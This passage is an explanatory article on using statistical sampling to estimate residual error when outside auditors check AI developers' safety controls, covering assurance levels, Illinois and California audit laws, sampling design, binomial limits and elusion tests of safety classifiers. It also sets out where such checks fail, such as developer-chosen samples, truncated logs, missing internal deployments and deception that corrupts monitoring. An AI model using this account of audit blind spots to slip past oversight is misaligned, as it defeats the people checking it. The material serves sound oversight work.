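# Estimating residual error by sampling in third-party audits of AI developers

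## What residual error is, and how AI developers are audited

Residual error is the error that remains after an organisation applies its safeguards. Auditors of public money estimate it by checking a random sample of records. Researchers and lawmakers are now building arrangements that could allow outside auditors to do the same at companies that develop advanced AI.

Suppose a developer says its safeguards stop its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks. An outside auditor gets access to a log of one million requests and the model's answers. An expert needs several minutes to judge each exchange properly, so the auditor has time to read only 3,000 of them and must use those to draw conclusions about the other 997,000. This example is invented, but the terms an auditor would use to describe it are standard.

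A *control* is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct errors. Here the controls might be the training that makes the model refuse, a classifier (a smaller model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content) and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts. An *error* is a record that breaks a rule the auditor wrote down beforehand, in this case an exchange in which the model gave real help with an attack. The *population* is all the records the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, here the one million exchanges, and the *sample* is the three thousand it reads. The *residual error rate* is the share of the population still in error after all controls and corrections have been applied. Nobody knows this rate, and the auditor knows only the rate in its sample.

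Suppose the auditor draws the three thousand exchanges at random and finds no errors. The residual error rate could still be above zero. If one exchange in every thousand were bad, a random sample of this size would miss all of them about 5 times in 100. An auditor working at a 95% *confidence level* accepts that chance of being wrong, and can report an *upper limit* of roughly 0.1%, which is the highest error rate consistent with the sample at that confidence level. In this log, that would be up to a thousand bad exchanges. The auditor should decide how many would be acceptable before looking at any records, by setting a *tolerable error rate*.

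The term "residual error" comes from the European Commission, whose departments report every year on how much of the EU money in their charge went out in breach of the rules. In the Commission's usage, residual errors are the ones that escaped every preventive, detective and corrective control. An eligibility check before a department pays a grant is preventive, an inspection of the beneficiary's accounts is detective, and clawing back a wrong payment is corrective. The same programme can therefore show a high error rate on the day of payment and a much lower residual rate some years later, once the recoveries are in. (National and EU auditors check this spending in layers, and the upper layers have repeatedly found errors that the lower ones missed.)

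An AI developer's controls can also be sorted into those that prevent, detect and correct errors. Refusal training and classifiers prevent errors, log monitoring detects them, and suspending an account or repairing a filter corrects them. Correction is more limited than in payments, where a paymaster can recover money, because a developer cannot take back an answer that a user has already read. An auditor who counts a suspended account as a corrected error will report a lower residual rate than one who does not, even from the same log, so the definition of a correction has to be in writing before the count starts.

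Risk also depends on how bad the errors are, so an error rate alone doesn't measure it. A thousand bad exchanges could explain a trick that any search engine returns, or provide working code for attacking hospital networks, and the rate would be the same. Risk can be high even when the rate is very low, if the most skilled attackers cause the few errors that get through. American law on AI catastrophes focuses on severity. One exchange in a million might be enough to cause the harm described in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which defines catastrophic risk by what a single incident could do: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

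### Who does the auditing, and what they can see

As of December 2026, AI auditing is hardly a profession yet. Small specialist evaluators do most of the work, including METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give assessors more access do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they keep substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

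Evaluators also depend on the companies for future access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, said evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators out of a common pool.

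A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. After several serious incidents in 2026, the chief executives of leading developers committed to independent evaluation. In September, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking for embedded evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as a company's highly privileged employees, and to be able to speak privately with staff. Developers don't have to meet these conditions. The signatories also allow an exception for sensitive customer data. A log of a million user requests contains a lot of such data, so an evaluator might not be able to read it freely even if the developer met every condition.

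Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much an audit can establish, with four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside, with safety classifiers on or off; written statements by the company; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
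| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of release decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; any process or decision the auditor asks about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supply |
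| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The scale is still a proposal. In January 2026, its proponents thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They gave 2027 as a possible but uncertain date for the two upper levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers (those at or near the state of the art) and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very rough, range from $300,000 for an audit at the lowest level to several million dollars a year at the highest.

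Brundage and colleagues write that an audit at either of the two lower levels can find mistakes but is less likely to find fraud, meaning intentional deception. Auditors first see logs at AAL-2, where they get samples and assume that these are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Random selection removes the need to assume that a sample is representative. If the developer instead chooses which three thousand records to hand over, the upper limit of 0.1% has no basis, however carefully the auditor reads them. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among the safeguards against selective disclosure that they want for the highest levels. The auditor in the opening case can pick at random from a complete log, which AAL-2 does not promise.

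An audit may also cover too few of a developer's systems. A developer runs many at once, including test versions, custom builds for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may establish that the flagship chatbot is under good control and miss something riskier elsewhere in the company, an error that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. The auditor's conclusion about the chatbot is sound, but a reader has applied it to the developer's other systems, which are a different population.

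The term "limited assurance" comes from older kinds of auditing, which distinguish it from "reasonable assurance". An auditor giving limited assurance does a modest amount of checking and words its conclusion negatively, saying that it saw nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. An auditor giving reasonable assurance does enough work to state positively, with high but not absolute confidence, that the claim holds in all important respects. Brundage and colleagues use the negative form in their sample conclusion for AAL-1, in which auditors with three weeks of outside access found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They concede that some standards in other fields would not count such a light engagement as an audit.

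Neither kind of assurance converts into a confidence level. Reasonable assurance is a judgement about the whole engagement, including the documents, the interviews and the candour of the people who gave them. A 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation in drawing one sample. An auditor can reach 95% confidence and still be far from reasonable assurance, for instance because the log it sampled left out one of the company's products.

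### What the law asks for

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a developer that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power and had revenue over $500 million in the previous year must hire a third party annually to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

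The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must then report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the internal controls in detail and explain its method. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

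California chose to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 2028 to draw up criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage one of these organizations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

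California's AB 1405 creates a public register by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits of compliance with state law on AI. They must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that suitable standards don't exist. They must also tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). For example, an auditor who read three thousand records out of a million, from a log with a missing month, would have to report the missing month. Virginia's legislators have so far only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills.

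At the federal level there are only voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These items concern who does the checking and who is accountable for it, and none is a statistical requirement. The White House has also drafted a separate voluntary framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish this framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard of evidence it sets, if any.

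None of the three statutes in Illinois and California prescribes a sample size, a tolerable error rate or a confidence level. AB 1405 comes closest, since it requires a registering auditor to describe the basis for any claim about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. An auditor could meet that requirement with a proper sampling plan or with a paragraph about its experience. In Illinois, any numerical threshold would have to come from interpreting "substantially" and "material", which the Act does not define, and its reference to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If a developer promises in its published framework that staff will review every high-risk alert within a day, and the auditor finds that they missed the deadline for 2% of the alerts it sampled, the Act gives no figure for deciding whether that is substantial compliance. California may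 go further. A group of experts was due to advise Newsom in November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, and whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators.

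## Defining the records, drawing the sample and bounding the error rate

Because the AI statutes prescribe no sampling plan, an auditor has to borrow one from financial and public-sector auditing, where the steps are settled. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), a working document for the national bodies that check EU spending, lists six. The auditor states the purpose of the test, defines the population and the unit, specifies in writing what counts as an error, calculates the sample size, draws and examines the sample, and evaluates the result. When each record gets a yes or no, auditors call this *attribute sampling*. It is established practice for invoices and grants, but its use on AI developers' logs is still mostly a proposal.

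### Choosing the unit

The sampling unit is the item the auditor draws and judges. At an AI developer, it could be a single request with its answer, an agent run (a task in which the model takes many actions by itself, such as running commands or opening web pages), an incident ticket, or a decision to release a model.

The choice of unit changes the error rate. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 agent runs of 500 actions each, and ten of the runs contain one harmful action each. Then 1% of the runs are in error, but only 0.002% of the actions. Both figures are correct, so the auditor has to choose the unit before anyone knows which would make the developer look better. If each action looks harmless on its own, a reviewer may need to see the whole run to recognise the harm. The run is then the better unit, even though it takes longer to read.

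The European Commission puts the smallest workable population for statistical methods at somewhere between 50 and 150 units, and suggests that auditors with fewer than that switch to a smaller unit, such as the payment claim instead of the whole project. If a developer made only twelve release decisions in a year, there are too few to sample and the auditor should read them all.

### Checking that the list is complete

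The auditor draws from a *sampling frame*, the list of records it has, which may omit part of the population. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of the international standard on audit sampling, requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population they draw from is complete. *AS 2315*, from the American audit regulator PCAOB, explains that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales that a company never booked, the auditor instead starts from the shipping documents and looks for the matching entries in the accounts.

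An AI auditor could work backwards in the same way from any record that a separate system keeps, such as customer billing or the count of requests at the network gateway. If the auditor drew 299 billed requests at random and found all of them in the log, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of billed requests were missing. It would need a different source to check requests that nobody pays for, including those from the developer's own staff.

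Leaving out internal use can lead to the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues warn of, since even a perfect log of the public chatbot contains none of the errors of a newer model that only the developer's researchers use. They want audits to cover internal deployment because a model can cause harm without being released to the public. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that the companies had not publicly deployed.

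A frame can also list every record but hold only part of some of them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports measurements that a provider of verification infrastructure made on its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider excluded 82 addresses because its readings of them may have been partial. For 74 of these, the tool had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. The other eight came from compressed pages that the tool had cut off at the same cap. A cryptographic fingerprint of a partial reading would be genuine, and any tampering would be detectable, but it would be evidence only about the first part of the page.

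Agent logs have the same weakness if the logging system stops at a size limit. The longest runs lose their final actions, and those may be the runs in which the model had the most freedom. A cluster of records at exactly the same length may mean that they were cut off. Checking lengths isn't enough to catch altered records. The same provider found 298 pages whose content had changed between two readings, and 294 of them had the same number of bytes both times.

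As a remedy, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record include a scope declaration with three fields: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. A record without this declaration can't support any conclusion beyond what it directly shows.

Excluding records raises the upper limit on the error rate. The 82 excluded addresses are 2.4% of the register. If an auditor sampled the other 3,331 and got an upper limit of 1% for some kind of error, the limit for the whole register would have to allow for all 82 having that error, which brings it to about 3.4%. Reading more of the 3,331 could not bring the register's limit below 2.4%.

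### Writing the test and setting the tolerable rate

Next the auditor writes down what counts as an error. IAASA asks for a definition that includes all the relevant conditions and no others. In its example, an audit of what customers owe a company, a payment posted to the wrong customer's account may not be an error, because the total owed is still right. The same mistake could matter a great deal in a search for fraud. In an audit of help with cyberattacks, a model that wrongly refuses a student's homework question has failed, but the auditor should not count that failure as an error. Experts may disagree about what counts as real help with an attack, but the auditor needs a written rule before it reads any records.

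Staff can break a procedure without causing an error. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that was properly authorised but lacks the required sign of approval. Deviations from a control therefore usually outnumber the errors that result. If a developer's staff missed their deadline for reviewing 2% of safety alerts, most of the late alerts may have been false alarms. An auditor who reports the 2% has to describe it as a rate of late reviews, not a rate of harm.

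The rule also has to cover records that the reviewer can't judge. Under the Irish standard, an item that the auditor can't test, for instance because the paperwork is lost, counts as an error. The auditor replaces an item to which the test doesn't apply, such as a cancelled cheque. An auditor of an AI developer following these rules would replace a request that the user withdrew before the model answered, and would count an exchange with a deleted attachment as an error. This is harsh on honest developers with poor archives, but otherwise a developer could improve its score by deleting records. The PCAOB is more lenient and lets the auditor leave missing items unexamined if counting them all as errors would not change the conclusion.

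The auditor sets the tolerable error rate last, just before drawing the sample. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control, and 10% or more when it has other evidence. For EU spending, the ceiling is 2% of the money. These figures can't simply be applied to AI, since a 5% rate of helping with cyberattacks would mean 50,000 cases in a million exchanges. The auditor also needs to estimate the actual error rate, using earlier audits or a small pilot sample. The European Commission observes that the test is pointless if this estimate is above the tolerable rate.

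### Drawing the sample

In a statistical sample, a random number generator selects the records, and every record has a known, nonzero chance of selection. An auditor can also start at a random point and take every twentieth record. This usually works, but the sample could be badly misleading if the log has a repeating pattern, for instance if every twentieth record is a harmless request from an automated test.

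Picking records by eye doesn't produce a random sample. The European Commission calls this "false random" selection, because people tend to pick records that are easy to find or assess, and nobody can measure the resulting bias. An AI auditor would also be unwise to let the developer generate the random numbers, or to announce them before the developer has frozen the log.

### Computing the upper limit

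Suppose a share *p* of the records is in error. One random draw misses the errors with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a clean sample, the upper limit is the rate at which this would happen just 5 times in 100:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor finds no errors in a sample of 59 records, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%. If the true rate were higher than that, the auditor would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. The limit falls to about 1% for 299 records without an error and about 0.1% for 2,995. It is always close to 3 divided by *n*, the number of records sampled, so a limit ten times lower requires reading ten times as many records.

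The 95% describes how the method performs over many audits, not the probability that this particular log's error rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how likely the various rates were before the audit.

When the sample contains errors, the auditor asks the same question about a sample with that many errors or fewer. If it found *k* errors, the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves

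Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, with *i* running from 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* records from *n*. Statisticians call this the exact binomial limit, and a spreadsheet returns it with BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*). For the auditor who reads 3,000 exchanges from a log of one million, it gives the following.

| Errors found in 3,000 | Rate in the sample | Upper limit | Bad exchanges the limit allows in the log |
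|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | about 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | about 2,600 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | about 3,500 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | about 5,600 |

A plan that requires a sample with no errors can easily fail a developer whose true error rate is acceptable. With a tolerable rate of 1% and a sample of 299 records, a single error raises the upper limit to 1.6% and the developer fails. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the tolerable rate, a sample of 299 will contain no errors only 22% of the time. The auditor needs 473 records to allow for one error and 628 to allow for two.

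Approximate formulas can seriously mislead auditors when a sample contains few errors. In one chapter, the European Commission calculates an upper limit of 2.3% on the error rate from 3 errors in 150 records. Its formula leaves out a square root, and the exact limit is about 5.1%. An auditor with a tolerable rate of 3% would therefore accept the population when the sample doesn't support doing so. Restoring the square root raises the figure only to 4.2%, because the formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when errors are few. The same chapter recommends a sample of 16 for a tolerable rate of 12%, but the upper limit is 17% even if all 16 records are free of errors. The Commission offers the chapter for general information, and EU rules don't require statistical sampling for the tests it describes.

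#### Small populations

The size of the population hardly matters when it is large. A sample of 299 records with no errors gives practically the same bound on the error rate whether the log holds a hundred thousand records or a billion. Population size starts to matter when the auditor reads a substantial share of the records, and the Commission's rule of thumb is to correct for it once the sample exceeds 10% of the population.

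The correction accounts for the auditor never drawing the same record twice. If *D* of *N* records are bad, a sample of *n* contains no bad records with probability C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*). Suppose a developer has 200 incident tickets and the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 100. If four of the 200 tickets were bad, the sample would miss all of them about 6% of the time, but if five were bad, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore four tickets, or 2%, compared with 3% from the binomial formula.

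The lower figure applies only to those 200 tickets. The binomial limit is the right one for predicting how the same team will handle next year's tickets, but the auditor also has to assume that nothing about the team or the incidents will change.

#### What auditors use in practice

Financial auditors often work with samples far smaller than 3,000. The European Court of Auditors (ECA), the EU's external auditor, sets minimum samples of 30 to 150 depending on risk. It aims for 95% confidence overall, but part of that can come from testing the controls. Where the risk is high and the controls are poor or untested, the sample must provide the full 95%, and the minimum is 150. Where the risk is lower and the controls are excellent, the sample needs to provide only 45%, and the minimum falls to 30.

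By the formula for a sample with no errors, each of the ECA's sample sizes gives an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate at its own confidence level. The smaller samples give that limit with less confidence, so the auditor needs other evidence to supply the rest. An AI auditor who used a sample of 30 without having tested the developer's controls would have an upper limit of 9.5% at 95% confidence.

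### Strata and weights

Simple random sampling gives every record the same chance of selection and requires no prior knowledge of where errors lie. However, reviewers spend most of their time reading ordinary records. If 5% of a million exchanges concern computer security, a sample of 3,000 will contain only about 150 of them. Even if none of those 150 contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate for security exchanges is 2%.

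An auditor can instead divide the population into groups, or *strata*, and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose it reads 1,500 of the 50,000 security exchanges and finds 15 errors, then reads 1,500 of the 950,000 others and finds none. The estimated error rate is 1% in the security stratum. That stratum makes up 5% of the log, so the estimate for the whole log is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. Dividing 15 errors by 3,000 records would give 0.5%, which is ten times too high. IAASA warns that the result from one stratum can only be projected to that stratum.

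Stratifying usually reduces the sample an auditor needs, but the saving depends on how the auditor divides the reading between strata. In this example, a cautious way to get an upper limit for the whole log is to compute each stratum's limit at 97.5% confidence, weight it by the stratum's share of the log, and add the two. This gives about 0.32%, mostly from the ordinary exchanges, where the auditor found no errors but read only one in 630. A simple random sample of 3,000 with two errors would have given 0.21%. With the stratified sample, the auditor has learned much more about the risky exchanges but somewhat less about the log as a whole.

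The PCAOB expects the auditor to examine one by one any records for which no sampling risk is acceptable, and to sample only from the rest. At an AI developer, the records examined one by one might include the release decisions for its most capable models.

Size-weighted sampling gives larger items a higher chance of selection. In monetary unit sampling, its usual form, a grant of €1 million is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a grant of €100,000. This suits public spending because large payments tend to contain large errors. An AI auditor could weight agent runs by the number of actions in them. If three of 300 runs drawn this way were bad, the auditor would estimate that 1% of all *actions* belong to bad runs, but the share of bad *runs* could be quite different. The method would also favour long runs, and harm does not necessarily increase with length, since a model can give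 away a working exploit in one short answer.

### Records picked for suspicion

An auditor who reads the exchanges that look worst will find more errors per hour than one who reads at random, so this is a sensible way to look for problems. But the auditor can't use the findings to estimate the error rate in the population. If 60 of 300 suspicious exchanges contain errors, the rate among those 300 is 20%. Nobody knows what chance each exchange had of being selected, so the auditor can't work out how many unread exchanges each error represents.

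The European Commission allows auditors to add a sample chosen for risk when a random sample has missed a high-risk area. Auditors analyse the errors in the added sample to find out what went wrong, but report them separately and leave them out of the error rate.

An auditor can sample suspicious records more heavily and still estimate the error rate for all records, provided it knows each record's probability of being drawn. Suppose an automated screen flags 20,000 of a million exchanges as suspicious. The auditor draws one in ten of these at random and one in a thousand of the rest. It finds 40 errors among the flagged exchanges and one among the others. Each of the 40 represents ten errors and the single error represents a thousand, so the estimate is 1,400 errors, or 0.14%. More than two-thirds of that estimate comes from one exchange the screen did not flag, which is why the auditor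 has to sample the records that a control passed as well as those it flagged.

Weights this uneven make the estimate vary more from sample to sample, and the exact binomial limit no longer applies to the total. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for such cases and tests it on data including 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya. The method sends more reviews to strata that are large and uncertain, but keeps the chance of selection above zero for every stratum with unread records. In the security example, if the error rate were 1% for security exchanges and 0.01% elsewhere, the underlying rule would put about a third of the reviews into the security stratum, which holds a twentieth of the log.

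### Records that come in clusters

Errors often come in groups. One user may send the same forbidden request a hundred times, or an agent may repeat a mistake at every step of a run. The limits above remain valid if the auditor draws each record separately from the whole log, but they may not if it draws users or runs and then reads many records from each. Auditors may be tempted to do this because they spend less time learning the context of each record.

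Survey statisticians measure the loss with a *design effect*. If the auditor reads *m* records from each cluster, and records in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ (0 if they have nothing in common, 1 if they are all good or all bad together), then *n* records carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same formula to panels of AI auditors that share a model, but it comes from survey sampling.

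Suppose the auditor reads 100 exchanges from each of 30 users and finds no errors. If errors from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 exchanges provide as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation is 1, they provide as much as 30. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a clean sample, because it contains no errors to compare, and must take a value from earlier data. A more cautious auditor would treat each user as a single unit and claim only what 30 clean users can support.

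When the ECA draws a sample in two stages, it adds 20% to the sample size to allow for unequal chances of selection at the second stage. That increase would be far too small in this example, where the auditor would need almost eleven times as many exchanges.

IAASA notes that when the errors in a sample share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may decide to find every item in the population with that feature and examine those too. If all the bad exchanges came through one customer's custom build, an auditor of an AI developer would want to read that build's log separately.

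### Detecting one failure and estimating a rate

Bodkin and colleagues have proposed random selection for a different kind of record. They worry that the responsible staff at leading developers, where AI now writes most of the code, no longer understand what they approve. In their *comprehension audit*, an outside auditor picks a piece of research work at random and questions the people who directed it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Staff may not use AI to produce their answers. If they fail, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

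Bodkin and colleagues use the "contribution" as their unit, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the developer trains its models. They define a contribution by its purpose, not its size, so one may consist of hundreds of separate code changes. They calculate how many random audits would give a given chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
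|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

By the formula for a clean sample, if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the probability that 17 random audits all pass is 0.75^17, which is less than 1%. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for three months. Their calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent. Assuming independence may be optimistic, since contributions from one overstretched team are likely to fail together.

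They recommend that auditors choose some contributions for their importance or because of warning signs, and a portion by random or stratified sampling so that the results can show trends. Auditors may normally drop an audit during preparation if the risk looks low, but not if the random draw selected it. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work is put on hold until it does, with the same restrictions as a failure. This closes the same loophole as the Irish rule on lost paperwork.

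Finding a failure is much easier than estimating how common failures are. If one of the 17 audits fails, the auditor knows that the problem exists, but the true failure rate could be well under 1%, and its upper limit is 25%. If all 17 pass, the upper limit is still 16%. Seventeen audits may be enough for Bodkin and colleagues' purpose, because a single failure already triggers closer scrutiny, but they would not support a claim that the staff understand 95% of their work.

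The European Commission describes *discovery sampling* for cases where a single error would be critical, such as fraud. The auditor assumes that the error rate is zero or close to it and takes a sample large enough to show if this assumption is wrong. The Commission warns that the method is poorly suited to projecting an error rate once errors are found. In an AI audit, it would suit testing a rule that the developer claims never to break, though the samples needed become impractically large for very rare failures.

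### Stopping when the results look good

All of these limits assume that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. Suppose an auditor with a tolerable error rate of 1% reads 299 records, planning to stop if it finds no errors. It finds one, so it reads on to 473, the size that allows for one error. If it has found two by then, it continues to 628. Each of these sizes is correct only if the auditor commits to it at the start.

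Using them one after another gives a developer that should fail several chances to pass. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the auditor has a 5.0% chance of wrongly concluding at the first look that it is lower. The chance of having made that mistake rises to 7.6% by the second look and 9.3% by the third. An auditor who recalculated the limit after every record and stopped at the first good result would make it even more often.

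The European Commission allows something similar in ordinary audits. When a result is inconclusive, auditors may draw additional records, pool them with the original sample and recalculate. In the Commission's example, a sample of 60 projects gives an upper error limit of 2.4%, above the 2% ceiling, so the auditor adds 18 more projects. The recalculation uses the usual formulas, which do not adjust for the auditor having already seen the first result.

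A *confidence sequence* solves this problem by giving a limit after each record, with at least a 95% chance that all the limits are correct together. The auditor can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. Lin and colleagues construct their sequence from imaginary bets. To test a candidate rate, say 1%, the auditor starts with a pot of 1 and bets on each record being clean, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 1%. By a result called Ville's inequality, if the bets are fair and the pot can't go below zero, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the pot reaches 20, the auditor can rule out the candidate rate.

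An auditor who stakes the whole pot on every record reaches 20 after 299 clean records, the same number as in the ordinary clean sample, but loses everything at the first error. If the auditor stakes half the pot each time, a clean record adds about 0.5% and an error halves the pot. The auditor then needs 595 clean records to reach 20, plus another 138 for each error. In exchange for reading more records, the auditor can stop at any time.

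An audit can require many expert reviews, and Lin and colleagues worked mainly on reducing that number. On the Kenyan data, they aimed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier type of confidence sequence needed a median of 4,021 expert reviews, and a traditional method with a fixed sample and equally few assumptions needed 4,154. Theirs needed 603, because it uses predictions of where the errors are likely to be to focus the reviews there. The guarantee holds even when the predictions are wrong, although the audit then takes longer.

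A margin of 2 percentage points is too wide to be useful for an error rate of 0.1%, and clever selection of records helps less at that level. Unless the auditor assumes something about where the errors are, any errors it missed could be in the records it was least likely to read. It would still need to read about 3,000 records and find no errors to get an upper limit of 0.1%, and more if it wanted the option of stopping early.

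## Estimating what remains after the developer's controls

A developer can count the requests its classifier blocked, and its staff can check how many of those were real attempts to get forbidden help. But an auditor can't work out from these figures how many forbidden requests got through. A classifier that stopped 15,000 forbidden requests may have missed 10 others or 50,000.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that this holds for any filter. The paper is about document search, where a filter picks the documents people will read, and nobody sees the relevant ones it leaves behind. The proof compares two collections whose picked documents are identical, but in one, none of the documents left behind are relevant, and in the other, all of them are. An auditor who reads only picked documents, however many, has the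 same evidence in both cases and must report the same bound. To hold for the second collection, the bound has to allow for every document left behind being relevant, which makes it useless.

The auditor therefore has to sample the *passed records*, which the control examined and let through. Lawyers already do this when they use software to find the documents relevant to a case. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the documents the software marked as not relevant, and use the number of relevant ones they find to bound how many the software missed. Auditors could run the same test on an AI developer's classifier.

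### A worked example

Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 requests, and a classifier blocks 20,000 of them and passes 980,000. In this simplified example, the classifier is the only control, so the model answers every request it passes. The auditor draws 3,000 passed requests at random and finds 3 violations, meaning requests for help that the written rule forbids.

The rate in the sample is 0.1%, so the best single estimate is that the classifier missed 980 violations. Each violation in the sample represents about 327 in the pile. The exact binomial upper limit for 3 errors in 3,000 records is about 0.258%, or about 2,530 missed violations.

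To estimate the classifier's *recall*, the share of all violations it caught, the auditor also needs the number of real violations among the blocked requests. Suppose reviewers read all 20,000 and confirm 15,000. The classifier then caught 15,000 of an estimated 15,980 violations, or about 94%. At the upper limit, it caught 15,000 of 17,530, so the auditor can report recall of at least about 86%.

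If 20,000 blocked requests are too many to read, the auditor can sample them too. Suppose it reads 1,000 and finds 750 real violations. Either sample could now be unrepresentative, so the auditor splits the 5% chance of error between them, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do in their two-sample method. Allowing 2.5% for each, the auditor can conclude that the classifier caught at least about 14,400 violations and missed at most about 2,860, so recall is at least about 83%.

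A developer can describe the same result by saying that 99.9% of the requests it answered were free of violations, or that its classifier stopped 94% of violations. The first figure is high mainly because few users ask for anything forbidden. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a starker example. If 1% of all items are relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant items a filter missed make up no more than 0.5% of the whole collection, the filter may still have missed half of the relevant items.

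The choice of denominator also matters. The error rate is 0.098% over all 1,000,000 requests, hardly different from 0.1% over the 980,000 passed. But if a bot then sent another million crude requests for malware and the classifier blocked every one, the rate over all requests would halve, even though users had still received the same 980 forbidden answers. An auditor can avoid this problem by taking the passed records as the population.

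### Subtracting the corrections

A developer may find and fix some of the missed violations after the classifier has let them through. To allow for this, an auditor can adapt the formula for the residual error rate in the regulation for the EU's 2021–2027 funds, published on EUR-Lex. It subtracts the corrections from the total errors and divides by the expenditure that remains in the accounts. For records instead of money, the formula is

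residual error rate = (projected errors − corrected errors) / (population − removed records)

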